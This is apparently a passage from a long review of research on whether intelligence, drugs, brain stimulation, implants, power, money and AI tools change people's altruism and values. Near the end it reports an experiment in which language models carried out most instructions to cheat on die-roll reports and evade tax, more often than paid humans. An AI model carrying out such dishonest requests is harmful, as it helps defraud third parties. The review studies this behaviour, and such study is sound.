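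*Learning to give* (2026) applies this method to siblings in a long-running study in Wisconsin. People with a higher genetic score for education were more likely to give blood, donate to charity and volunteer. The score explained only about 2% of the variation in these behaviours, and much of the link disappeared after the researchers accounted for years of education. The score had no clear link with informal helping, such as doing a favour for a neighbour.

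*Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences* (Graeber, Maneein and Schröder, 2026) found something similar among about 2,300 German adults. People with higher genetic scores for cognitive ability were more trusting, less inclined to take revenge and slightly more likely to lend friends money or belongings. They were no more likely to help friends and placed no more importance on being there for others. The study includes few siblings, so it relies on statistical controls for the parents' education and jobs, which may miss part of the family's influence.

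The study could have missed an effect of intelligence on altruism as large as the one found in Sweden. The genetic score explains about 11% of the variation in test results, a correlation of 0.33. If an extra standard deviation of intelligence raises altruism by 0.15, an extra standard deviation of the score should raise it by only about 0.05. Graeber and colleagues estimate 0.016, with a margin of error that reaches almost 0.06, so their result is compatible with both the Swedish one and no effect.

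Neither study found any link with everyday helping, and this is more informative. Someone who cared more about other people in general would presumably help friends and neighbours more, as well as giving blood. Clever people may give more partly because charities and blood banks recruit educated people, who are easier to reach and more likely to know someone who already takes part.

The effect on political values is larger. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 300 Minnesota families, some with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics in their early thirties. Among siblings, an extra standard deviation of IQ was associated with views 0.26 standard deviations further left overall. Siblings with higher IQs tended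 to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. For example, they were less likely to think that obedience is among the most important virtues in a child.

Edwards and colleagues also used genetic scores, adjusting for the average of the two parents' scores so that only the random part of inheritance remained. They divided the score's effect on political views by its effect on IQ, and estimated that each standard deviation of IQ shifts views by 0.54 of a standard deviation. This is probably too high, because the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The method also assumes that the genes affect politics only through intelligence, but Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that the genes might also act through personality.

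This is perhaps the best evidence that intelligence changes what people value, and it favours the view that enhancement would change values rather than merely magnify them. But becoming less authoritarian is different from becoming less selfish. Support for sharing wealth more equally is more relevant to selfishness, and the evidence that intelligence increases it is weaker. In the Minnesota families, the link between intelligence and economic views was less robust, and an earlier meta-analysis had found that more intelligent people were very slightly more conservative about economics. Edwards and colleagues add that intelligent people may just be good at spotting which beliefs carry prestige. If so, enhanced people would move toward whatever views their society admires, and those might not be generous.

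### People who reason about morality for a living

Intelligence tests don't measure moral reasoning, so perhaps practice at ethics would do more to make people less selfish. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) by comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. They asked about behavior such as voting, giving blood, answering students' e-mails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against records. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others.

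The ethicists held stricter views on some questions. About 60% of them thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. So years of skilled reasoning seem to have changed what ethicists believe much more than what they do. This supports Persson and Savulescu's point that people often know what is right and fail to do it. But the study can't show what the same people would have been like if they had gone into another field.

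An experiment with students had a more hopeful result. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The share of larger campus food purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who discussed meat, and stayed at 52% among those who discussed charity. A good argument can evidently change behaviour in someone who hasn't heard it before. Ethics professors heard the arguments long ago and have had time to think of replies. A cleverer person would understand such arguments faster but would also be better at inventing excuses, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

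### Beyond the normal range

Nearly all this evidence compares people whose abilities have long differed. The Swede with the higher test score had been cleverer than his twin since at least the age of 18, and by his forties he had had decades of different books, jobs and friends. Enhancing a 45-year-old would raise his ability without giving him that history. The closest evidence on changes within one person comes from cognitive decline. Elinder and Erixson cite a study by James (2011) in which elderly Americans became less likely to give to charity as their thinking deteriorated. This fits the idea that thinking supports generosity, though people with dementia may stop donating because they are ill or can no longer manage a chequebook.

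Enhancement could also raise intelligence far beyond the range studied. The top band in the Swedish data is everyone with an IQ above about 126, so the study provides little evidence about people at 150 and none about people at 200. If we generously assume that intelligence causes the entire 0.15 link with self-rated altruism and that the link continues in a straight line, raising everyone's IQ by an enormous 50 points would increase altruism only modestly, by half a standard deviation. The average person would then be at today's 69th percentile for altruism.

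The change would matter more at the extremes. If altruism follows a bell curve and the whole curve moves, the share of people more than three standard deviations below today's average would fall from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 4,300. A sixfold drop in the number of extremely callous people would answer Persson and Savulescu, unless the number of people able to cause a catastrophe rose more than sixfold. But a survey of 581 men would probably include only about one person that callous, so it can't show whether intelligence affects such people.

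Greater ability could also change the rewards for cooperating. The Warwick students did well by cooperating because each of them needed a partner, who could retaliate if cheated. In the longer games, steady cooperation was worth 192 units, while cheating a conditional cooperator brought 50 at once and an average of 75 afterwards. If a player became powerful enough to take more than 117 at once, cheating would earn more than cooperating, and a selfish player who had cooperated out of foresight would defect for the same reason.

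## How steady adult values are, and what drugs, stimulation and implants do to them

Adults' values change even without enhancement. Someone who cares mostly about her career at 25 may care more about her children and her town at 45. So before attributing a change in someone's values to a drug or implant, it helps to know how much those values would have changed anyway.

### What a decade does to values

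Most research on this uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which people rate how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. Some of these values tend to conflict. The conflict most relevant to selfishness is between self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, and self-transcendence, which covers benevolence (care for the people around you) and universalism (concern for everyone). Researchers usually score each value against the person's own average, so the scores reflect priorities rather than a tendency to rate everything as important.

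*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020 and tested whether people who cared about a value more than others in one survey still did in a later one. The correlation, which would have been 1 if everyone had kept their rank, averaged 0.53 between 2008 and 2009 and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Most of the change in rank therefore appeared within the first year, and the next eleven years added little.

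These figures give a rough estimate of lasting change if we assume that the one-year correlation is below 1 only because people answer questionnaires inconsistently. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 then corrects for the inconsistency and gives a 12-year correlation of 0.83. A typical person's lasting change on any one value would be √(2 × (0.53 − 0.44)), or about 0.42 standard deviations, up or down. An increase of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

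The youngest group, born between 1980 and 1992, changed most. Leijen and colleagues also compared the order of each person's nine values in 2008 and 2020. The correlation averaged 0.48 in the youngest group and 0.64 among baby boomers. But the youngest group had only 106 people, and the study excluded the roughly three-quarters of the original panel who missed a survey. It also measured the value of power with a single item, "social recognition", which is a poor stand-in for wanting to control other people.

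Average values change less than individual ones because individual changes partly cancel out. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* uses 10,860 people from the same panel. If its yearly estimates hold for ten years, universalism rises by 0.21 standard deviations and achievement falls by 0.15. Benevolence doesn't change on average, because it rises among younger adults and falls among older ones.

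*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar shift among 7,833 people in Germany, surveyed at various times between 1990 and 2016 as they aged from about 21 to their mid-forties. Self-enhancement fell by about 0.5 standard deviations among people with higher education and about 0.7 among everyone else, while self-transcendence rose by about 0.3. Most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the late thirties.

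People seem to become a little less focused on themselves as they get older. But the German survey measured self-enhancement by asking how important it was to succeed at work and be able to afford things. A 45-year-old with a good job and a house may rate these lower just because she already has them.

### Lasting change and passing moods

When someone gives a new answer to an old question, they may have changed their mind or they may just be having an odd day. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data*, found a way to tell these apart using an American survey that questioned the same people three times, two years apart. They predicted each person's third answer from the other two:

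expected third answer = constant + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

If people change their minds permanently, their second answer predicts their third better than their first does, and *φ* is close to 1. If they have settled views but report them unreliably, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and *φ* is 0.5.

One survey question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three surveys, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If their views were settled and the changes were only random slips, about half (129) should have repeated the new answer in the third survey. 147 did, which leaves about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

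About 40% of the 183 questions showed no sign of lasting change. On most of the others, under 1% of people changed lastingly in two years, which would come to about 5% in a decade. Views on gay rights were an exception, probably because there was so much public argument about them at the time. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) ran 536 tests with a different method. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of the tests, and a model of lasting change fitted better in 16%. Lasting change was favoured in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home.

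Perhaps lasting change often depends on something that stays in place and keeps causing it. For example, a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, and friends at a bar expect to see you again. An implant would also be a continuing cause, unlike a single pill.

Other researchers have found more change over longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) finds strong evidence of lasting change within people, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* examines 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and reaches much the same conclusion. It also finds that lasting change is less common among American college graduates than among other Americans. This is some reason to doubt that better-educated people are always revising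 their views, although many graduates may have revised theirs before they were first surveyed.

Many of these questions are about politics, religion or daily habits, so they are an imperfect guide to final values.

### Whether people see the change coming

People deciding whether to have an enhancement will probably compare their enhanced selves with their present selves. The better comparison is with who they would become without it, but people may be bad at imagining that.

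*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In its study of values, 2,717 people rated how much ten of Schwartz's values mattered to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, a typical 30-year-old expected her values to change less by 40 than a typical 40-year-old thought hers had changed since 30.

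Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the study of values didn't follow anyone over time, so the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. He also noted that people who expect to change may still predict their present score if they don't know the direction of the change. Suppose a woman knows that her interest in success will probably change by 2 points, but has no idea whether it will go up or down. Her best guess is her present score, so the researchers would record a predicted change of 0 and an actual change of 2, although she was under no illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and found the same gap.

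*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 college students and 203 students about to graduate, though only for a year or less. The researchers asked the students to predict their future personality and values, then measured both again later. The students changed much more than they had predicted, mainly because few expected to get worse, even though about as many got worse as got better.

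Careless answers could explain part of that result. A student who rates kindness 8 in one survey and 7 in the next counts as having changed, even if she was just less careful the second time. Her prediction doesn't include this kind of error. Kiley and Vaisey's findings suggest that careless answers and passing moods are common.

Researchers have also disagreed about a large American study of life satisfaction. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson found that people's satisfaction changed more than they had predicted (*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, 2020). Busseri and Harris replied that only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much (*Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, 2020). Both findings are true of the same data. The average person predicted a change of 0.82 points on a 0-to-10 scale and experienced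 one of 0.97, a real but modest gap.

People also underestimate changes in personality. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change between ages 15 and 90, and compared the answers with data on 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans thought personality changed less than health, income or self-esteem, but in the data it changed about as much as many of these. Even so, agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, rose by only 0.22 standard deviations over those 75 years.

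So the illusion is probably real but smaller than the press first suggested. It makes a transformative choice harder, because someone who expects to stay the same without the enhancement will blame the enhancement for changes that would have come with age anyway.

### Drugs that people take to think better

Healthy people who want to think better mostly take modafinil or stimulants such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine. These drugs do less than their reputation suggests. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) combines 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants, and finds small improvements. *Enhancement stimulants* describes an earlier placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, in which researchers found no effect on memory, creativity or several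 other abilities. That trial was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

Everyday problems are messier than memory tests, so *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil on the knapsack problem, in which people choose from items of different values and weights to get the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Forty healthy people took part, according to the British Psychological Society's *Smart drugs aren't so smart after all* (2023). The doses were probably 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine or 200 mg of modafinil, with at least a week between sessions. These figures come from *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), the registration of a trial with the same drugs and a very similar design.

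All three drugs made people spend longer on each problem and make more moves, but the value they got into the bag fell slightly. On methylphenidate they took about 50% longer, Good Morning America reported, and people in the most productive quarter on placebo often fell to the bottom quarter. Some of that reversal is probably luck, since people who do unusually well in one session tend to do less well in the next.

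In comments published by the University of Cambridge, the researchers said that the drugs "do motivate one to try harder" but made thinking more erratic. So these drugs, which people buy to improve their ability, seem to work at least partly on motivation. But people who are willing to spend longer on a puzzle don't necessarily care less about others. A student who works until midnight on Ritalin may be just as generous as before, or may neglect a friend who needs her, and these trials can't show which because the knapsack problem involves no other people.

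### Drugs that change how people treat others

Other experiments have measured motives directly. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 175 healthy adults a single dose of citalopram (30 mg), levodopa (150 mg) or a placebo. Citalopram is an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, and levodopa is a treatment for Parkinson's disease that the body turns into dopamine. Participants then made about 170 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. Sometimes they would receive the shocks themselves, and sometimes a stranger would. The table shows how much money they would give up, on average, to prevent one shock.

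| Drug | Shock to self | Shock to a stranger | Stranger ÷ self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p | 1.26 |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p | 1.22 |
| Levodopa | 35p | 35p | 1.00 |

People on citalopram gave up more money to prevent pain, both a stranger's (29p more) and their own (25p more). The weight they put on the stranger's pain compared with their own therefore hardly changed. They had come to mind pain more, or money less, rather than becoming kinder. Levodopa changed the amounts people gave up by less, but it lowered the relative weight they put on the stranger's pain by about a fifth.

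If levodopa also lowered the weight people put on other people's money by a fifth, the average Swiss student's weight in the earlier example would fall from 0.33 to 0.26, just below the point at which the fraud becomes more attractive than the invention. We can't assume that the effect carries over from shocks to fraud, but the example shows how a modest change could matter when the stakes are high.

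Raising dopamine can make people share more equally. Ignacio Sáez and colleagues (2015), in *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans*, gave 35 healthy people 200 mg of tolcapone on one day and a placebo on another. Tolcapone slows the breakdown of dopamine, especially in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. In games about dividing money with a stranger, people chose more equal divisions on tolcapone than on the placebo. Sáez and colleagues concluded that the drug had made people dislike inequality more, rather than value the stranger's money more.

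That is another reason not to rely on a single weight, since *a* could stay at 0.25 while the person's behaviour became fairer. Researchers have also tested tolcapone as a way to improve memory and attention, so a drug someone takes to think better could change how they share without their noticing. The study was small and measured the effects of only one dose.

Much larger effects appear in people who take dopamine drugs for years. Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine in the brain. Some patients develop impulse-control disorders and start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found such a disorder in 17% of those taking an agonist and 7% of those who weren't. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients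 and estimated that about half of those who had ever used an agonist would develop such a disorder within five years, compared with 12% of those who never had.

It is less clear whether these patients' values have changed. Many are ashamed of the gambling, hide it from their families and, like the smoker, would rather be free of the craving, so on David Lewis's theory gambling isn't one of their values. The urges usually fade when doctors reduce or stop the drug, though this can take months. But the money they lost is gone, whether or not they wholeheartedly wanted to gamble.

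### Electric current

A weak current through the scalp can also change behaviour. In *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2017) had 145 people roll a die in private and report the results. Half of the possible results paid money, so an honest group would report winning about half the time. People who received sham stimulation cheated on an estimated 37% of the rolls where lying would pay, compared with about 15% for those who received real stimulation over the right prefrontal cortex.

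The stimulated people still wanted money and held the same beliefs about whether cheating was wrong. The current seems to have helped people who were torn about cheating, but it had little effect on those who cheated at every opportunity. This suggests it would do little to change the most dangerous people. In a follow-up with 156 people, it didn't reduce lies that benefited someone else.

In an earlier experiment, the neuroeconomist Christian Ruff, who also worked on the honesty study, and his colleagues Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr (2013) stimulated much the same area while people divided money with a partner. Participants gave more when the partner could punish them for being unfair, but less when the partner could do nothing. Testing only the first situation would have wrongly suggested that the current made people generous.

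More recently, Jie Hu, Marius Moisa and Ruff (2026) used alternating current to synchronise activity in the brain's frontal and parietal regions. Their 44 participants each made 540 choices about dividing money, and became slightly more willing to give when the two regions were synchronised. No one could punish them, so the shift is closer to a change in *a* itself. The effects of a session like this usually wear off within hours, and there is little evidence about what years of daily sessions would do.

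### Implants

Deep brain stimulation delivers current continuously through electrodes in the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. Some patients have changed strikingly. One Dutch patient, a man of about 60 with obsessive-compulsive disorder, developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after surgeons implanted electrodes. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Another Dutch patient, a man with Parkinson's disease, could move well only at settings that made him manic. With the current off, he was lucid but bedridden, and he chose to have it on.

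Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen (2018) searched more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*. They found that ethicists repeatedly claimed deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality, but very few studies had collected first-hand evidence. Much of the debate was based on a handful of unusual patients.

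Jonathan Pugh and colleagues, including Savulescu, replied that claims about stimulation changing personality were exaggerated but not baseless. They doubt that the trials Gilbert and colleagues want could show whether the current directly changes personality. A patient who can suddenly walk again may become more assertive because of the current, the lower doses of medication or the walking. Pugh and colleagues think it matters more whether the change is good or bad for the patient. That is reasonable for a doctor advising a patient, but anyone predicting the effects of enhancement needs to know the cause. If the cause is walking again, a healthy person who can already walk would not change in the same way.

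Brain-computer interfaces mostly read signals from the brain rather than stimulate it, so they are less able to alter motives directly. In 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, which he uses to control a computer. In interviews in 2025, he described studying again, building a career as a speaker and feeling that he had potential. These sound like old ambitions that had become possible again. But he is one enthusiastic volunteer, and people disappointed with their implants give fewer interviews.

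An implant can still become part of how someone sees herself. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had a device that warned her of seizures, and she told Gilbert that it had become part of her. She grew more confident and did things she had been afraid to do. When its maker ran out of money, she had to have the device removed, and she grieved for it. The device only gave her information, so her new confidence probably came from knowing when she was safe.

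### How these changes compare with ordinary ones

| Influence | Change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of adult life, on average | Universalism up 0.21 standard deviations, achievement down 0.15 | Probably permanent |
| Twelve years of adult life, typical individual | About 0.42 standard deviations on each value, in either direction | Mostly permanent |
| One dose of levodopa | Weight on a stranger's pain down by a fifth | Probably hours |
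| One session of stimulation | Cheating down from 37% to 15% | Probably hours at most |
| Dopamine agonists | Impulse-control disorders in 17% of patients, compared with 7% | Usually until some time after treatment stops |

The figures are in different units, so a pill's effect can't be converted into years of ageing. The panel studies asked people what matters to them, while the experiments observed what they did with money and shocks. A small change in values could cause a large change in behaviour, particularly in someone who was already undecided. To compare the effects of drugs and ageing properly, researchers would have to use both kinds of test on the same people for years, alongside a group who took nothing.

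The difference in duration is clearer. Ordinary change is slow and tends to last, whereas the effects of a single dose or stimulation session appear within hours and wear off. A person who takes a drug every day might keep its effect, lose it as her brain adapts, or build new habits that outlast it. Single-dose experiments can't show which of these will happen.

The long-term evidence comes from patients rather than healthy volunteers. Changing the chemistry or electrical activity of an adult patient's brain can create strong new wants, which can last as long as the treatment does. But this evidence can't establish how often the same thing would happen in healthy people, because patients differ from them in relevant ways. Someone with Parkinson's disease, for example, starts with too little dopamine and takes high doses of medication for years, and the disease itself can dull motivation.

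Doctors also prescribe dopamine agonists, usually at lower doses, for restless legs syndrome, which doesn't destroy dopamine cells as Parkinson's disease does. Some of those patients become compulsive gamblers too, so the drugs can evidently have this effect without Parkinson's disease. A healthy person who took them to become more motivated would run a similar kind of risk.

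## What power, money and AI tools do to people's motives

A promotion, an inheritance or an AI assistant lets someone do far more than before but doesn't act on the brain. If their motives change afterwards, the likely causes are the experience of having new abilities and the habit of using them.

### Whether power corrupts or reveals

Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as having the means to impose your will on people who can't do the same to you, and the freedom to choose how. Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt. If he was right, most people will care less about others once they have it. A rival hypothesis is that power frees people from having to please others, so they act on the motives they already had. Kind people would then treat others better and selfish people would treat them worse, much as the magnification view predicts for enhancement.

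Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) found support for the rival hypothesis in *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power*. They distinguished people who mainly respond to others' needs from people who keep track of what they give and get. They then reminded participants of power indirectly, for example by having them sit in a professor's chair. The reminder made the first group more considerate and the second more self-interested.

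Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and people with a strong one acted less selfishly. In the experiment, students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, then chose how many points, up to 10, to take from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5, whatever their moral identity. Those who wrote about power took about 5.5 if their moral identity was strong and about 7.5 if it was weak.

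DeCelles and colleagues think this happens because power affects what people notice, which would mean that it does more than remove restraints. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more aware of moral issues and made the others less aware.

Much of this evidence depends on priming, in which a subtle reminder is supposed to change how people behave. Bargh also ran the best-known priming experiment, in which students walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), independent preregistered studies have largely failed to reproduce such effects, and priming theorists have mostly abandoned the research. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, and in two of them the usual reminders of power didn't even make people feel more powerful.

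If a reminder doesn't make anyone feel powerful, the experiment can't show what power does. These failures therefore weaken the older evidence but don't show that either hypothesis is false. The survey of working adults avoids this problem, but employers don't hand out power at random, so someone who feels powerful at work may have got there by being ruthless.

### Experiments with real power

A better method is to give randomly chosen people actual control over other people's money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) did this with 478 Swiss business students, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader could leave the payments at a default level, give up a little to help the followers, or choose an "antisocial" option that gained the leader 50 points and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had one follower and others had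 three. Some also had a "very antisocial" option that gained them 150 points and cost the followers 180.

When leaders had one follower and no very antisocial option, 39% chose to harm their follower. This rose to 61% when they had three followers, and to 59% when they had one follower and a very antisocial option. With three followers and that option, it was 78%.

The earlier formula can test whether bigger temptations alone could explain the increase. A leader who gives followers' money a weight of *a* prefers the antisocial option to the default if 50 − 60*a* is positive, that is, if *a* is below about 0.83. The leader prefers the very antisocial option to the default if 150 − 180*a* is positive, which gives the same threshold. The number of followers doesn't change the threshold either, because their total loss is the same however many there are. So if leaders had kept a fixed weight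 on their followers' total losses, extra power should not have made more of them abandon the default for a harmful option.

This looks like evidence that power lowered the weight, but there are other explanations. With three followers, each one loses only 20 points from the antisocial choice, and a leader who thinks about individuals rather than totals may find that easier to accept. The very antisocial option may make the merely antisocial one look moderate. A leader's guilt might also depend on whether she cheats, not on how much she takes. If harming followers feels as bad to her as losing 100 points, the same guilt will lead her to refuse 50 points and accept 150. Bendahan and colleagues prefer the explanation that power makes it less painful to break social norms, but their experiment can't rule out the others.

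In a second experiment, before students knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked them what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% endorsed the antisocial option. The leaders then made 15 decisions. After five, 72 of the 168 leaders gained two more followers, and after ten, the same 72 could also choose the very antisocial option. Among leaders who had not endorsed antisocial choices, 47% of those with little power made none in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

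Power made people much more likely to break their own rule, although about half of the leaders broke it without extra power. This is hard to call a change in values, because the leaders may still have believed that what they did was irresponsible. They could gain money, up to $98 for the most successful, and nobody could punish them.

The experiment also tested whether power mainly brings out existing differences between people. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test of honesty made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their scores didn't predict who would resist the effect of power. Students who had behaved selfishly in an earlier game also showed no clear sign of responding more strongly to power. These results are evidence against the idea that power corrupts only people who were already selfish, but the high-power group had just 72 leaders, so the experiment could have missed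 a moderate difference.

Power did increase antisocial choices more in leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) suggest that power might raise narcissism most in such people, particularly the belief that they are entitled to more than others. However, testosterone levels were not randomly assigned, so a related trait could be responsible.

The evidence that power changes how people think comes from *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019), which varied the same two kinds of power and found that leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning. This is more like a change in the person than a response to temptation, but it may last only as long as the power does. Neither experiment followed leaders after they lost power.

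### Gifts and lottery wins

Money also gives people new options. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), Ryan Dwyer and colleagues report on a study in which anonymous donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each. On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity.

Dwyer and colleagues asked half of the recipients to tweet about their spending and the other half to keep it private. They expected the public group to be more generous, but the two groups spent similar amounts on others. So recipients don't seem to have been generous just to impress their Twitter followers, although they all knew the researchers would see what they spent.

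The $6,400 includes spending on friends and family, some of which can also benefit the recipient, as when a parent buys a better car for the household. Recipients may also have felt that they ought to pass some of the money on because it was a gift from strangers, and they might not feel that way about a raise. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to believe that a sudden gain turns most people selfish. It can't show whether the money made them kinder, because they may already have wanted to be generous but couldn't afford it.

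Lotteries allow researchers to study larger sums over longer periods. Luck decides how much each player wins, so comparing winners is almost like an experiment. David Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green surveyed American winners for *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (2006). Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution in general, but their views on inequality and social insurance hardly differed from those of smaller winners.

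This pattern suggests that the winners' self-interest stayed the same while their circumstances changed. Estate taxes fall on the rich, so a person who had always preferred policies that suited her would start to oppose them once she was rich. *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* by Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald (2014) compared the same British people before and after a win and found a broader shift. Winners moved toward the political right and became less egalitarian, and the shift was larger among those who won more. Some of them may really have changed their minds about fairness, perhaps because they found it more comfortable to think that the rich deserve what they have.

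Lottery winners' daily lives change less than one might expect. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would keep working and earn about $1,000 a year less.

These studies are much more informative than experiments in which people merely think about money. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* describes an attempt to reproduce one of those experiments. Students who had been thinking about money behaved no differently from anyone else when given a puzzle.

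### Letting a machine do the cheating

AI gives ordinary people an assistant that will carry out their instructions, which used to require money or authority. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when those instructions can include cheating.

In one experiment, 597 Americans saw a series of ten die rolls and earned money according to the numbers they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. The actual rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple computer program by writing a rule for what to report after each possible roll, picking a set of examples to train the program on, or turning a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy"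 to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Entered the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a repeat of the experiment with 801 people, participants in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as those in the table.

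Köbis and colleagues had assigned participants to conditions at random a few minutes earlier, so people in one condition were probably no greedier than those in another. The researchers think the conditions differed in how uncomfortable cheating made people about seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who enters a six after rolling a one is plainly lying, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine and avoid thinking about them.

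Suppose that typing in false numbers feels as bad to a woman as losing 40 cents, while turning the dial feels as bad as losing 10. If full cheating earns her an extra 25 cents, she will cheat with the dial but not by hand. She likes money and dislikes lying just as much in both cases, but the dial gives her an excuse that makes cheating feel less bad.

This is the most plausible reading, but it leaves some things unexplained. People who wrote explicit rules had to specify every lie, so they had no such excuse, yet about 25% of them cheated, compared with 5% of people who reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this. Perhaps people find it easier to order a lie than to tell one. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the discomfort is an inference from behaviour. Some participants may also have taken the dial's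 profit setting as permission to use that setting. The results were similar when the ends of the dial had different labels, but those labels didn't mention lying either.

People now instruct most AI systems in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write such instructions for machine or human assistants. Participants classified about 25% of their own instructions as requests for dishonesty, and there was no clear evidence that they made these requests of machines more often than of humans. The researchers gave the instructions to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 975 people who were paid to follow them. In this task and a similar one about tax evasion, people carried out about 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60 to 95%.

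Those models are now old, and explicit warnings against cheating made them comply less often. But the finding shows how behaviour can get worse without anyone's motives changing. A dishonest employer has always needed employees willing to help, and many weren't. If machines replace them, the same employer can do more harm, which adds to Persson and Savulescu's worry about more and more people being able to cause a catastrophe. Not needing willing helpers would matter even more for someone who controlled a superintelligence.

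Delegating a decision can make people behave better or worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an earlier experiment in which people who hired someone else to divide money tended to choose whoever would give least away. In the paper's own experiment, groups had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and delegating to artificial agents increased cooperation. One possible reason is that people who have to set a plan in advance can't back out when someone else contributes too little. A tool's effect on behavior seems to depend on which temptations it removes and which it adds.

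### Chatbots that take the user's side

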